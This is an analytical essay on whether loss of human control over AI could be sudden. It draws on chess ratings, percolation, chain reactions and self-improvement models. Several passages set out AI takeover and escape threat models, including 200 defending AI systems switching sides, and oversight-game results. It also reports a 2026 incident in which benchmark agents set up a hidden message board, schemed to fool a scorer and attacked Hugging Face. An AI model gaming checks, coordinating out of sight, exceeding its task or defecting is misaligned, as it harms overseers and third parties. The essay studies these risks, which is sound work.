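In *Horses*, a talk published in December 2025, Andy Jones, an early researcher at the AI company Anthropic, uses chess to argue that steady progress can bring a sudden change. He says that computer chess has improved by 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, and that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 but would lose 90% ten years later.

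Those numbers don't fit the formula. Going from 90% to 10% takes 763 points, which is about 15 years of progress at 50 points a year. Ten years would bring only 500 points, enough to move a player from about 81% to 19%. Draws make the mismatch slightly worse, since someone who wins 90% of games and draws a few others has an expected score above 90%.

Uneven progress explains part of the gap. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has programs play each other on standard hardware. The record rating rose in roughly a straight line between 1984 and 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of progress, slightly less than the earlier estimate. At Jones's rate, making four years of progress in one year would add around 150 points to the decade's total, bringing it to 650. A player would then go from scoring about 87%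 against programs to scoring about 13%, which is close to Jones's figures.

The jump came partly from new software and partly from faster computers, because the association moved some programs to better hardware at about the time that a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. A human opponent would face both improvements, but the jump in rating overstates how much the software alone had improved.

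Jones's starting figure also seems too high. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best program overtook the best human player in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2,902 and Garry Kasparov 2,851. If programs gained 50 points a year, the best program of 2000 would have been rated about 2,600. Kasparov would have scored about 81% against it, and a grandmaster rated 2,600 would have been its equal. To score 90%, a player would have needed a rating of about 2,985, which no human has reached.

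The figure for 2010 is easier to believe. Counting forward from 2006 and including the jump gives a rating of about 3,250, and Kasparov would have scored around 9% against a computer with that rating. These are rough estimates, since computers and people mostly earned their ratings against different opponents. But they suggest that the best human player's score fell from about 81% to 9% in ten years, nearly as large a change as the one Jones describes. An ordinary grandmaster would have passed the halfway point earlier.

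Other histories of the same contest describe a slower transition. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* recounts that several grandmasters had lost games to computers by 1989. It took another eight years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Kasparov, then world champion, and about ten more for computers to become completely dominant. Deep Blue won that match by only 3½ to 2½, and AI Impacts notes that one win didn't make it the better player overall. Computers took about 49 years to go from beginner's level to superhuman play. So the transition was short compared with the history of computer chess, but it wasn't sharp even for a response lag of three years.

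More general abilities might cross the human range faster. Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles, according to AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, so hardware alone would have to double 13 to 25 times to produce a full transition. The same essay very roughly estimates that human brains gain about 300 points per doubling in size. If AI systems improved with hardware at that rate, two and a half doublings would be enough. But brain size is a poor guide to computer hardware, so the estimate mainly shows how much the width of the transition could vary.

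The first of Jones's two other examples is the replacement of horses by engines. He says steam engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, and then 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. If relative advantage grew by 20% a decade, a rise from a 10% share to a 90% share in 20 years would imply an exponent of about 12. An exponent that high is plausible in a market, where a farmer who finds a tractor slightly cheaper may sell all of his horses. But fuel and feed prices also affected the decision, so better engines alone can't explain the timing.

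Jones's last example is his own job. In 2024, he and other experienced employees answered about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. Anthropic's model Claude began answering some of them that December, and six months later Jones was getting 80% fewer questions. The change was much faster than in chess, and a manager who needed a year to reorganise a team would have found it sudden. This is one person's account of one workplace, however. Claude was answering 30,000 questions a month by then, many more than people had ever asked the human experts, so its speed and convenience probably mattered as well as its skill.

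### Experiments with weaker overseers

Chess is weak evidence about whether people could keep control of AI systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The researchers had language models play games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to uphold it. They used the results to give each model one Elo rating as an attacker and another as an overseer.

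They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. They assumed that skill at a particular game, $E$, depends on general ability, $g$, in three stages:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play properly. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, its skill rises linearly with intelligence, with slope $\alpha$. Above $g_2$, more intelligence doesn't help, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game, where models stopped improving once they had found the best strategy.

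This curve has corners but no jumps. Its slope affects how quickly one side can overtake a fixed opponent. The transition takes 763 points of general ability with a slope of 1 and half as many with a slope of 2.

The main experiments used four games. The last column of the table gives the researchers' estimate of how often oversight would succeed if the attacker were 400 points ahead in general ability.

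| Game | What the overseer had to do | What happened as general ability rose | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers had to identify one hidden enemy | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge had to choose the correct side of an argument | Judges improved but debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer had to spot a harmful change to a program | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
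| Wargames | A monitor had to prevent an AI's escape in a simulated story | Monitors improved but attackers barely did | 9.4% |

The much higher result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked sides at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play in the other games would almost never succeed. In an even contest where each point of general ability adds one point of skill, a side 400 points behind would win 9.1% of the time. The estimates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are hardly better than that.

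Engels and colleagues calculated these success rates from straight lines fitted to the ratings, rather than observing them directly. Their models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274, so no overseer faced an attacker 400 points stronger. The calculation also assumes that the lines continue beyond the models tested and never level off. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the results don't show how systems much stronger than these would behave.

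The slopes also need careful interpretation. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers did better because they more often produced a change that worked, but their working changes were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker attackers. In Wargames, another language model narrated the game and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the result may partly reflect that model's storytelling habits. The finding for Debate held on three sets of questions, but on a fourth, the performance of both judges and debaters stayed mostly flat.

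The estimates also allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then checks the next, until the chain reaches the strongest system, and every check has to succeed. Whether a chain helps depends on which side the game favours. Suppose general ability translates point for point into skill and the attacker is 400 points ahead. If the game is even, a single check succeeds 9.1% of the time, while two checks across gaps of 200 points both succeed only 5.8% of the time. If the game gives the overseer a 300-point advantage, the chance that every check succeeds is 36% with one check, 41% with two and 38% with three. The percentages in the table use the best number of checks for each game, so simpler arrangements would do no better.

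If oversight has to work repeatedly and one failure would permanently end human control, the risk compounds from round to round, as it does in long tasks. Engels and colleagues express this risk as a half-life, the time until the chance of having lost control reaches 50%. With one round a month, the half-life would be less than six years at a 99% success rate and less than seven months at 90%.

Repeated rounds could also help the overseers. They could study a failed attack, repair the weakness it revealed and withdraw the attacker's permissions. Few attackers would get hundreds of fresh chances. But the attacker might also learn from its failures, and a single flaw in a trusted model could affect every later check in a chain. The experiments held both sides' methods fixed, whereas real oversight changes over time.

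Another limitation is that the attackers had been told to play a part. A model that describes an escape convincingly may be unable to carry one out, and a model that wanted to escape might behave differently from one told to pretend. The experiments provide evidence that oversight can depend on relative ability in different ways, but they can't show how likely people would be to lose control.

### When a lead becomes decisive

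The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. The holder could be an AI system or a group of people using one. Bostrom argued that a single project is more likely to gain such a lead if AI abilities grow very quickly, because its rivals would have less time to catch up.

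Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart, and $m$ in the contest function is 2. If ability doubles every year, the leader is 41% ahead and would win a conflict about 67% of the time. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable as the follower and would win more than 99.9% of the time. A six-month lead can therefore become decisive just because progress speeds up. This assumes that the follower can't copy or steal the leader's work, which would reduce the lead.

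An AI takeover would require more than a lead over other AI projects, since the winner would also have to overcome everyone else. This became a point of dispute after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. In *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk, Clara Collier criticised the book's account of how AI would become so dangerous.

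In a later online discussion, Collier called taking over the world a "two-place function", meaning that it depends on the opposition as well as the AI. She doesn't think a system becomes able to do it at a particular IQ. She expects a very wide range of ability in which AI systems exceed human experts but still can't take over by themselves. The outcome in that range would depend on how people respond, including people with their own AI systems. Like Luuk, she thinks that needing to run slow physical experiments could hold a system back, and biologists she has spoken to doubt that the biological technology in some takeover stories would work without such experiments.

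Her point fits the contest function, in which $A$ alone doesn't determine who wins. An AI system that could defeat the world of 2026 might fail against a later world with better computer security and capable AI defenders. But if the exponent were high, people could remain in control throughout a wide safe range and then lose control after a fairly small change in relative advantage. Collier gives a good reason to doubt that the threshold lies just above human ability, but her argument doesn't establish how steep the curve is once a system reaches that threshold.

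Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replies that the "it" in the book's title already means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over. If people build a weaker system that tries and fails, they may learn something, but they still won't have experience with a system that could succeed. Collier accepts that a system capable of takeover is by definition capable of takeover. What she disputes is that every misaligned superintelligence would be one. She seems right that the definition can't settle this. It tells us which system would be dangerous, but we would still need to know how strong the opposition was to work out when such a system would arrive. (The two also disagree about how much people could learn from weaker systems.)

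Another participant in the discussion with Collier argued that the safe range must end eventually, because human control will one day be a handicap. Teams of a person and a chess program once had an advantage over programs playing alone, but now the person mainly adds mistakes. If the same thing happened in other areas, people who insisted on approving every decision would weaken their own side. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on human judgement indefinitely. However, the argument gives little indication of how long the range would last, and chess players start with the same pieces, whereas people would start with control of the computers, the electricity supply and the law.

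Skill can make up for some disadvantage in resources. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* discusses games in which the computer starts with fewer pieces than its human opponent, and suggests that a program trained specifically for such games would probably win easily. An ordinary program may do worse because it has learned to play from an equal position. Greater resources can hold off a more skilful opponent, but perhaps only until that opponent has practised playing at a disadvantage.

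The defending AI systems might also change sides. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes the book as saying that thousands of superhuman systems could wait until a change of strategy "would be militarily successful". A defection both weakens one side and strengthens the other. If people had 1,000 units of strength, including 200 AI systems, and their opponents had 700, people would win under the square law with about 714 units left. If the 200 AI systems defected, people would have 800 units against 900. They would lose all 800, and their opponents would have about 412 left, even though nobody's ability had improved.

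But the defectors would have to trust one another and act at about the same time. Collier asks why even copies of the same AI would stay perfectly aligned with each other throughout a takeover. If some copies stayed loyal or reported the plan, the others' defection would have less effect, and the defenders might have time to respond.

Other critics of the takeover story question whether there would be a decisive contest. A group that becomes stronger than everyone else can often get what it wants through ordinary economic and political processes. AI systems might earn money, run companies, advise governments and take on more responsibilities each year. At some point they could win by force, but they might have little reason to try, since force is risky and destroys things they could otherwise buy. Power would pass to them gradually, without any single system or day deciding the outcome.

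One reply is that this could still end in the slow but irreversible loss of control described earlier, for example if the economy became too dependent on AI systems for a government to restrict them. Competition could push people toward that outcome even if most of them disliked it, because a company or country that refused to hand decisions over to AI systems would fall behind.

Another reply is that gradual gains in wealth and influence would also change who would win a later conflict. An attempt by AI systems to seize control of all the world's productive resources might be hopeless if they held 10% of them but succeed easily if they held 60%, and people would then have to negotiate with that possibility in mind. The AI systems' share could grow over decades, while the likely winner of a conflict changed within a few years. Whether they would then use force depends on their goals and on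 how well peaceful methods are achieving them.

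## Connection and self-sustaining spread

In the earlier example, the 200 AI systems that changed sides had to act at about the same time, so they needed some way to communicate. Even if links between agents appear one at a time, a whole population can become connected within a narrow range in the number of links. The same mathematics applies to things that spread, such as neutrons in a reactor or copies of a program. If each event causes, on average, slightly less than one further event, the process dies out, but if it causes slightly more than one, the process can sustain itself.

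### How a network becomes connected

Suppose links form between randomly chosen pairs in a large population of AI agents until each agent has $c$ links on average. While $c$ is below 1, the agents form many small, separate clusters. Once $c$ is above 1, a single cluster contains a substantial share of the agents, however large the population is. Physicists call the appearance of this large cluster percolation.

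Let $S$ be the share of agents in the largest cluster. An agent is outside the cluster if none of its links leads into it. On average it has $cS$ links to agents in the cluster, and when links form at random, the chance of having none is $e^{-cS}$. The share inside is therefore

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

Zero always solves this equation. When $c$ is above 1, a second, positive solution appears, and it gives the size of the large cluster.

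| Average links per agent | Share of agents in the largest cluster |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | close to 0% |
| 1.01 | 2% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |

The share rises steeply from zero without jumping. Just above the threshold, each extra 0.01 links per agent brings roughly another 2% of the agents into the cluster. The curve has a corner at $c = 1$, where its slope changes from 0 to 2.

The transition at an average of one link per agent is less sharp in small networks. At exactly that point, the largest cluster among $n$ agents typically has around $n^{2/3}$ members, which is about 100 out of 1,000 agents (10%) but only about 10,000 out of a million (1%). The range of $c$, the average number of links per agent, over which the transition happens also narrows as the network grows, from roughly 0.1 for 1,000 agents to 0.01 for a million. The same rise in connection would therefore look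 more abrupt in a larger population.

Random links describe some real systems poorly. If 1,000 agents can all read the same message board, each needs only a link to the board for all of them to be in contact. A population could then go from complete isolation to complete connection in an afternoon, without passing through the stages in the table.

### Networks that depend on each other

A true jump is possible when two networks depend on each other. Buldyrev and colleagues introduced the standard model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009). When a node in one network fails, any node that depends on it in the other network fails too. That failure can cut off other nodes in its network, which bring down their partners in the first network, and so on. A 2010 overview with the same title gives the example of power stations connected to computer servers, in which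 one station's failure can black out more than half the system.

In the simplest case, every node has one partner in the other network, and both networks have $c$ random links per node. A node works only if it belongs to the large cluster in its own network and its partner does so in the other. The equation for the working share becomes

$$S = \left(1 - e^{-cS}\right)^2$$

Below 2.455 links per node, zero is the only solution. At 2.455, the working share jumps to 51%.

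The jump also happens in the other direction, as nodes fail. If two such networks have four links per node and 30% of the nodes in one of them fail at random, 56% of all nodes still work. At 38%, 37% still work, and at 39% the whole system collapses. In a single network with four links per node, the large cluster would shrink gradually and disappear only when 75% of the nodes had failed.

*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) calls the collapse a hybrid transition because it combines a jump with features of a continuous change. The working share falls faster and faster before the jump, which would give some warning to anyone measuring it. The jump disappears if few enough nodes depend on the other network.

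Buldyrev and colleagues found that interdependent networks are more fragile when some nodes have far more links than others, even though the same unevenness helps a single network tolerate random failures. This could matter for loss of control if essential services came to rely on AI systems that relied on those services in turn. But the exact thresholds apply to idealised random networks, and engineers would have to map the real dependencies to find out whether such a collapse was possible.

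### Percolation during training

Connections between ideas might explain why AI models learn some abilities suddenly. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an artificial language that had a grammar and rules about which words could go together, just as a man can walk in English but a telephone can't. The language had 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties, both divided equally among ten classes. Each entity could appear with only 15% of the properties in its class.

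The researchers trained a small GPT-type model to write sentences in this language, unscramble sentences and write sentences containing given words. The model saw new examples at every training step, so it couldn't succeed by memorising whole sentences. It learned the grammar after about 100 steps. After about 1,000, it rapidly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together, and it soon got better at the other two tasks. It learned which descriptions suited which entities much later, and more gradually.

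To explain this last stage, Lubana and colleagues drew a graph with entities on one side, properties on the other and a link between any two that had appeared together in the model's training data. If "man" has appeared with "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" only with "walk", the model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic, because a chain of links runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic". With few links, such chains are short and rare. Near the percolation threshold, separate clusters join up, and the model could in principle infer many new combinations.

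For a random graph with $E$ entities and $K$ properties, the threshold comes when the number of links is about

$$\sqrt{E \times K}$$

which is around 4,000 links in the main experiment. If links accumulate steadily during training, a model should need twice as much training to reach this point when its language has four times as many properties.

This prediction held for the model's ability to match descriptions with entities. The model also scored 30–35% on that test, while memorising the pairs it had seen could have earned it at most about 20%. But for unscrambling descriptive sentences, the transition point rose with the number of properties to the power 1.5, not the predicted 0.5. Four times as many properties would require eight times as much training. Lubana and colleagues couldn't explain that exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities.

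Percolation theory correctly predicted how one transition would move, in a model simple enough that the researchers knew the structure it was learning. The theory predicts a sharp bend followed by a steep rise, rather than a jump. Lubana and colleagues left tests on ordinary language models to future work. Such tests would be harder because nobody has a complete list of the structures in human language. But if researchers could identify the structure behind a dangerous ability, they might be able to measure how much of that structure a model had learned before the ability appeared.

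### The reproduction number and the nuclear pile

The reproduction number, $R$, is the average number of new cases, copies or events that each existing one causes. In a nuclear chain reaction, it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces through fission. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the chain reaction as a comparison for AI. Adding a little more uranium moves $R$ smoothly from just below one to just above it. The individual neutrons behave as before, but the reaction now sustains itself instead of dying out.

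If $R$ is below one, a single event leads to $R$ more on average, then $R^2$, then $R^3$ and so on. Counting the original event, the total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - R}$$

which is 10 events at $R = 0.9$ and 100 at $R = 0.99$. As $R$ approaches one, the average total grows without limit.

When $R$ is above one, growth can sustain itself, but the first few cases may by chance cause no others. If the number of new cases per existing case follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events, the chance that one introduction takes off solves the same equation as $S$ in a random network, with $R$ in place of $c$. At $R = 1.05$, that chance is 9%, so about nine in ten introductions die out. With 50 separate introductions, the chance that at least one takes off is 99%. A few harmless incidents are therefore weak evidence that $R$ is below one.

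When $R$ crosses one, what can happen in the long run changes, but whether the change is sharp depends on how quickly each generation of events follows the last. At $R = 1.05$, a thousandfold increase takes about 142 generations, which is about six days if a generation lasts an hour and nearly three years if it lasts a week. At $R = 2$, the same increase takes about ten generations.

Nuclear engineers rely on this difference. Most neutrons emerge from a fission almost instantly, but less than 1% emerge seconds or longer afterward. As long as a reactor needs those late neutrons to keep its reaction going, its power changes slowly enough for operators to control. If the reaction could continue without them, the reactor's power could multiply many times in a second.

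In an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether weaker systems would give much warning of what stronger ones could do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued that a slightly less capable system would come before an incredibly capable one and would have almost as large an effect on the world. Yudkowsky answered that physicists in Chicago had an almost critical nuclear pile an hour before they had the first critical one, but the almost critical pile didn't produce most of a chain reaction's power.

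The pile is a good counterexample to the idea that something 95% as advanced must have nearly as much effect. But people could also see its threshold coming. They knew which quantity to measure and that its critical value was one. Neutron counts rise as a pile approaches criticality, so physicists can plot the reciprocal of the count as they add material and estimate where it will reach zero. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where the corresponding thresholds for AI are.

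Their main evidence that such thresholds exist for intelligence is that human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have similar gross anatomy, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Christiano objected that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes a smooth relationship between technology and impact without establishing one. Christiano's objection weakens the comparison, but it doesn't rule out a threshold in some ability that nobody is deliberately improving. *If Anyone Builds It* also says that its central argument doesn't require thresholds, but that they matter because they make it risky to wait for obvious signs of danger.

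### Could AI systems spread by copying themselves?

For an AI system that copies itself without permission, $R$ is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down. It is the product of how often a copy tries, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how long the copy survives. Suppose each copy tries once a day and succeeds 5% of the time. If defenders remove each copy after 15 days on average, $R$ is 0.75, and one escape leads to an average of four copies, including the first. If removal takes 25 days, $R$ is 1.25, and the number of copies can grow until they run out of suitable computers.

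The threshold in this example is 20 days. The defenders could therefore cross it by getting slower, even if the AI system hadn't improved, or avoid crossing it by getting faster. As in the contests described earlier, $R$ depends on the system's advantage relative to the defenders, not on its skill alone.

Tests of self-replication have mainly measured whether models are able to do it. *RepliBench*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides the task into obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters out of its developer's computers, starting the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number fell to nine. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies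 that would last. The institute concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of self-replication.

The results describe an early-2025 model, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest systems can do now. A threshold at $R = 1$ follows from the mathematics, but the tests did not measure how close any system was to it. Doing so would require knowing whether and how often a system would try to copy itself, and how quickly companies and governments would remove the copies.

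### How a behaviour spreads among agents

Behaviour can spread even when nothing copies itself, because people and AI agents respond to what others do. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom would join a riot once a certain number of others had joined. One person would riot alone, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, nobody follows the first person and only one person riots.

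The two crowds are almost identical, yet one ends up with 1 rioter and the other with 100. In a 2002 model, the network scientist Duncan Watts placed such people on a random network, where they respond to the share of their own contacts who have joined. If everyone joins once a fifth of their contacts have, one person can set off a large cascade when people have between about one and six contacts on average. With fewer contacts, the network is too disconnected, and with more, a single participant is usually too small a share of anyone's contacts to persuade them. Adding connections can therefore make a behaviour less likely to spread, which never happens in simple percolation.

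A cascade could be more abrupt among copies of the same AI model than among people, if the copies all need about the same amount of encouragement to join. Suppose 1,000 agents will each join an unauthorised project once 50 others have. Nobody else joins if 49 agents start the project, but everyone does if 50 start it. Differences in the agents' instructions and experience would make the cascade more gradual.

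An attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how quickly many agents can take up the same behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 agent records and the messages the agents exchanged. On 8 July, OpenAI began tests that ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. To pass, an agent had to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag" as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake.

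OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, and some noticed traces of other agents there. One agent used the repository to create a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

Much of the discussion was about how to fool the program that scored the tests. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. (As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version made no such check.) They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked.

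Early on 11 July, one agent found that it could make Hugging Face's servers return unrelated data by uploading a malicious dataset. After another agent repeated the trick and posted it on the board, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

The figure of 700 out of 1,200 understates how completely the behaviour spread, because the 1,200 includes every agent that used the board over five days. METR identified 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. More than 90% of them quickly joined, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. By 16:00 UTC on 11 July, most messages on the board were about the attack. The change was sudden for any overseer who needed more than a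 few hours to respond.

Milder misbehavior preceded the attack. According to METR, OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training as early as May. The board itself was more than two days old when the attack began, and its users had spent much of that time looking for ways to cheat.

The numbers fit at least three explanations. There may have been a threshold, with a few attackers drawing in the rest. The agents may instead have made similar decisions independently once they all knew that the method worked, regardless of how many others had joined. Some may also have been following instructions. One agent sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work traceable to it.

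The agents on the board were also a small, selected minority of those launched, and they had usually found it while looking for ways around impossible tasks. New batches launched on 10 and 11 July added more users, so contagion wasn't the only reason the numbers grew. To measure a threshold, researchers could run similar agents repeatedly and vary how many others appeared to be already taking part.

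METR also warns that its staff relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the material, and that some activity was missing. But fine details don't affect the main finding that hundreds of agents meant to work separately changed what they were doing within a day.

The attack slowed on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once, but they included the runs of all the central coordinators it had identified. The attackers had also failed to find anything useful for fooling the scorer, so it is unclear how much losing the coordinators mattered.

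### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors, which could in turn be better at AI research, creating a feedback loop. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that this doesn't require one program to rewrite its own code, because people, AI agents and automated tests could form the loop together. It also warns that greater use of AI in research isn't enough to show that such a loop sustains itself. The next section discusses how uncooperative behaviour might also spread from AI systems to their successors.

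Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out what would be enough. They define algorithmic efficiency, $A$, as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, so $A$ doubles when developers can reach the same level with half as much. Greater efficiency affects later progress in two ways. It may leave harder problems to solve, which slows research down, and it makes AI systems more capable, which speeds research up. The combined effect is an elasticity, $\varepsilon$, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when $A$ rises by 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is constant and other inputs stay fixed,

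$$\frac{dA}{dt} = gA^{\varepsilon}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate when $A$ is 1. If $\varepsilon$ is below one, the growth rate falls as $A$ rises. At exactly one, growth is exponential. Above one, progress keeps accelerating without more staff or computing power.

It would be hard to tell from the rate of progress whether this threshold had been crossed. Suppose efficiency is initially tripling each year. After one year, the growth rate would be 12% higher if $\varepsilon$ were 1.1 and 10% lower if it were 0.9. Doubling the growth rate would take 4.6 years at 1.1 but only 11 months at 1.5. If $\varepsilon$ stayed above one forever, the equation would eventually give infinite efficiency, so some limit it leaves out would have to slow growth before then.

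To estimate how close AI research is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues multiplied three quantities:

- how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort grows
- how much effective research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much capability grows when algorithms become more efficient

The product of the three quantities has to exceed one. The first is estimated at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs had each been roughly tripling every year. The third is estimated at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second, the gain in AI research productivity from each extra point on the index, would therefore have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, which is one point higher, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

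They had almost no direct evidence for this second quantity. As a rough check, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the required 15%, so by this estimate the loop was not yet self-sustaining. Meeting the requirement would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

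Self-reported gains are probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and people's work is only one part of AI research. Both problems suggest the true figure was below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and newer models may add more per point than older ones. The researchers think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The 15% requirement is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues mention a more recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency is improving tenfold a year, not threefold. If research inputs were still only tripling, the requirement would fall to about 7% a point, below the estimate of 9%. But the inputs may have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The published figures are therefore not enough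 to tell which side of the threshold AI research is on. The threshold comes from a model, and its position depends on numbers that AI companies could measure but mostly haven't published.

Even if the product rose above one, it might not stay there. If a process accounts for half the cost of training, an AI that made it free would only double overall efficiency. AI research could also run short of computing power for experiments, or of good data. Progress would then spurt and slow down. The spurt could also be narrow, with AI getting much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but not at those that need broader judgement.

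*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the same feedback with a reproduction number, which measures how much each gain in AI capability helps later research relative to how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small extra gain grows from one generation of AI systems to the next if this number is above one, and fades if it is below one. In the paper's basic model, more money or computing power can speed up progress without changing the number, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop sustains itself.

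The time it takes to develop a successor also limits how quickly the feedback can work. If a gain takes six months to lead to better research, an extra gain can double no faster than every seven years at a reproduction number of 1.05, every ten months at 1.5, or every six months at 2.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback, starting in 2026. The table shows how long his model takes to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is competent at many tasks, and then superintelligence. His formula gives the peaks in the first column.

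| Peak reproduction number | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback matters even when the reproduction number never reaches one, and the times do not drop sharply when the number rises slightly above one. In the third row, the number falls back below one well before AGI, but the earlier gains remain. For a response lag of six months, the last step from AGI to superintelligence is sharp only in the bottom row. These dates are not forecasts. Burtsev set the no-feedback timescale to match expert surveys and chose the other main values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, since nobody has measured them.

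He also shows that a group of companies can sustain the process together when none could do so alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, their combined reproduction number is 1.1. A regulator that assessed each company's internal research separately would find both numbers below one and could miss the feedback between the companies.

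## The race between AI capability and human oversight

If AI speeds up AI research, people will have less time to study each generation of systems before the next one arrives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the problem as a capability–control gap:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

Here $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and $C_{\text{control}}$ is the ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, limit and stop it. The formula is only shorthand for a comparison, because no common scale exists that would let anyone subtract one quantity from the other.

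The gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster, but when people lose control also depends on where each starts. Suppose a company's AI agents take 200 risky actions a day and its staff can properly review 1,000. If the number of actions grows by 50% a year and reviewing capacity by 10%, the staff can keep up for about five years. At another company, the agents take 2,000 risky actions a day and the staff can review 1,000. Neither number is changing, but half of the actions already go unreviewed.

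To set a danger level for the gap, researchers would have to work out which failures the safeguards must prevent and what would happen if those failures occurred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets no such level and allows that reliability might decline gradually instead of dropping suddenly at a particular point. It also warns that a single total could hide a serious weakness. For example, getting better at reading an agent's logs wouldn't make up for giving the agent a password that lets it turn logging off.

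If a company gives its agents a new tool every month but needs three months to test each one, about three untested tools will be in use at any time. The company can avoid this by holding back each tool until its tests are finished, so slow oversight is dangerous mainly when deployment doesn't wait for it.

### How oversight can tip

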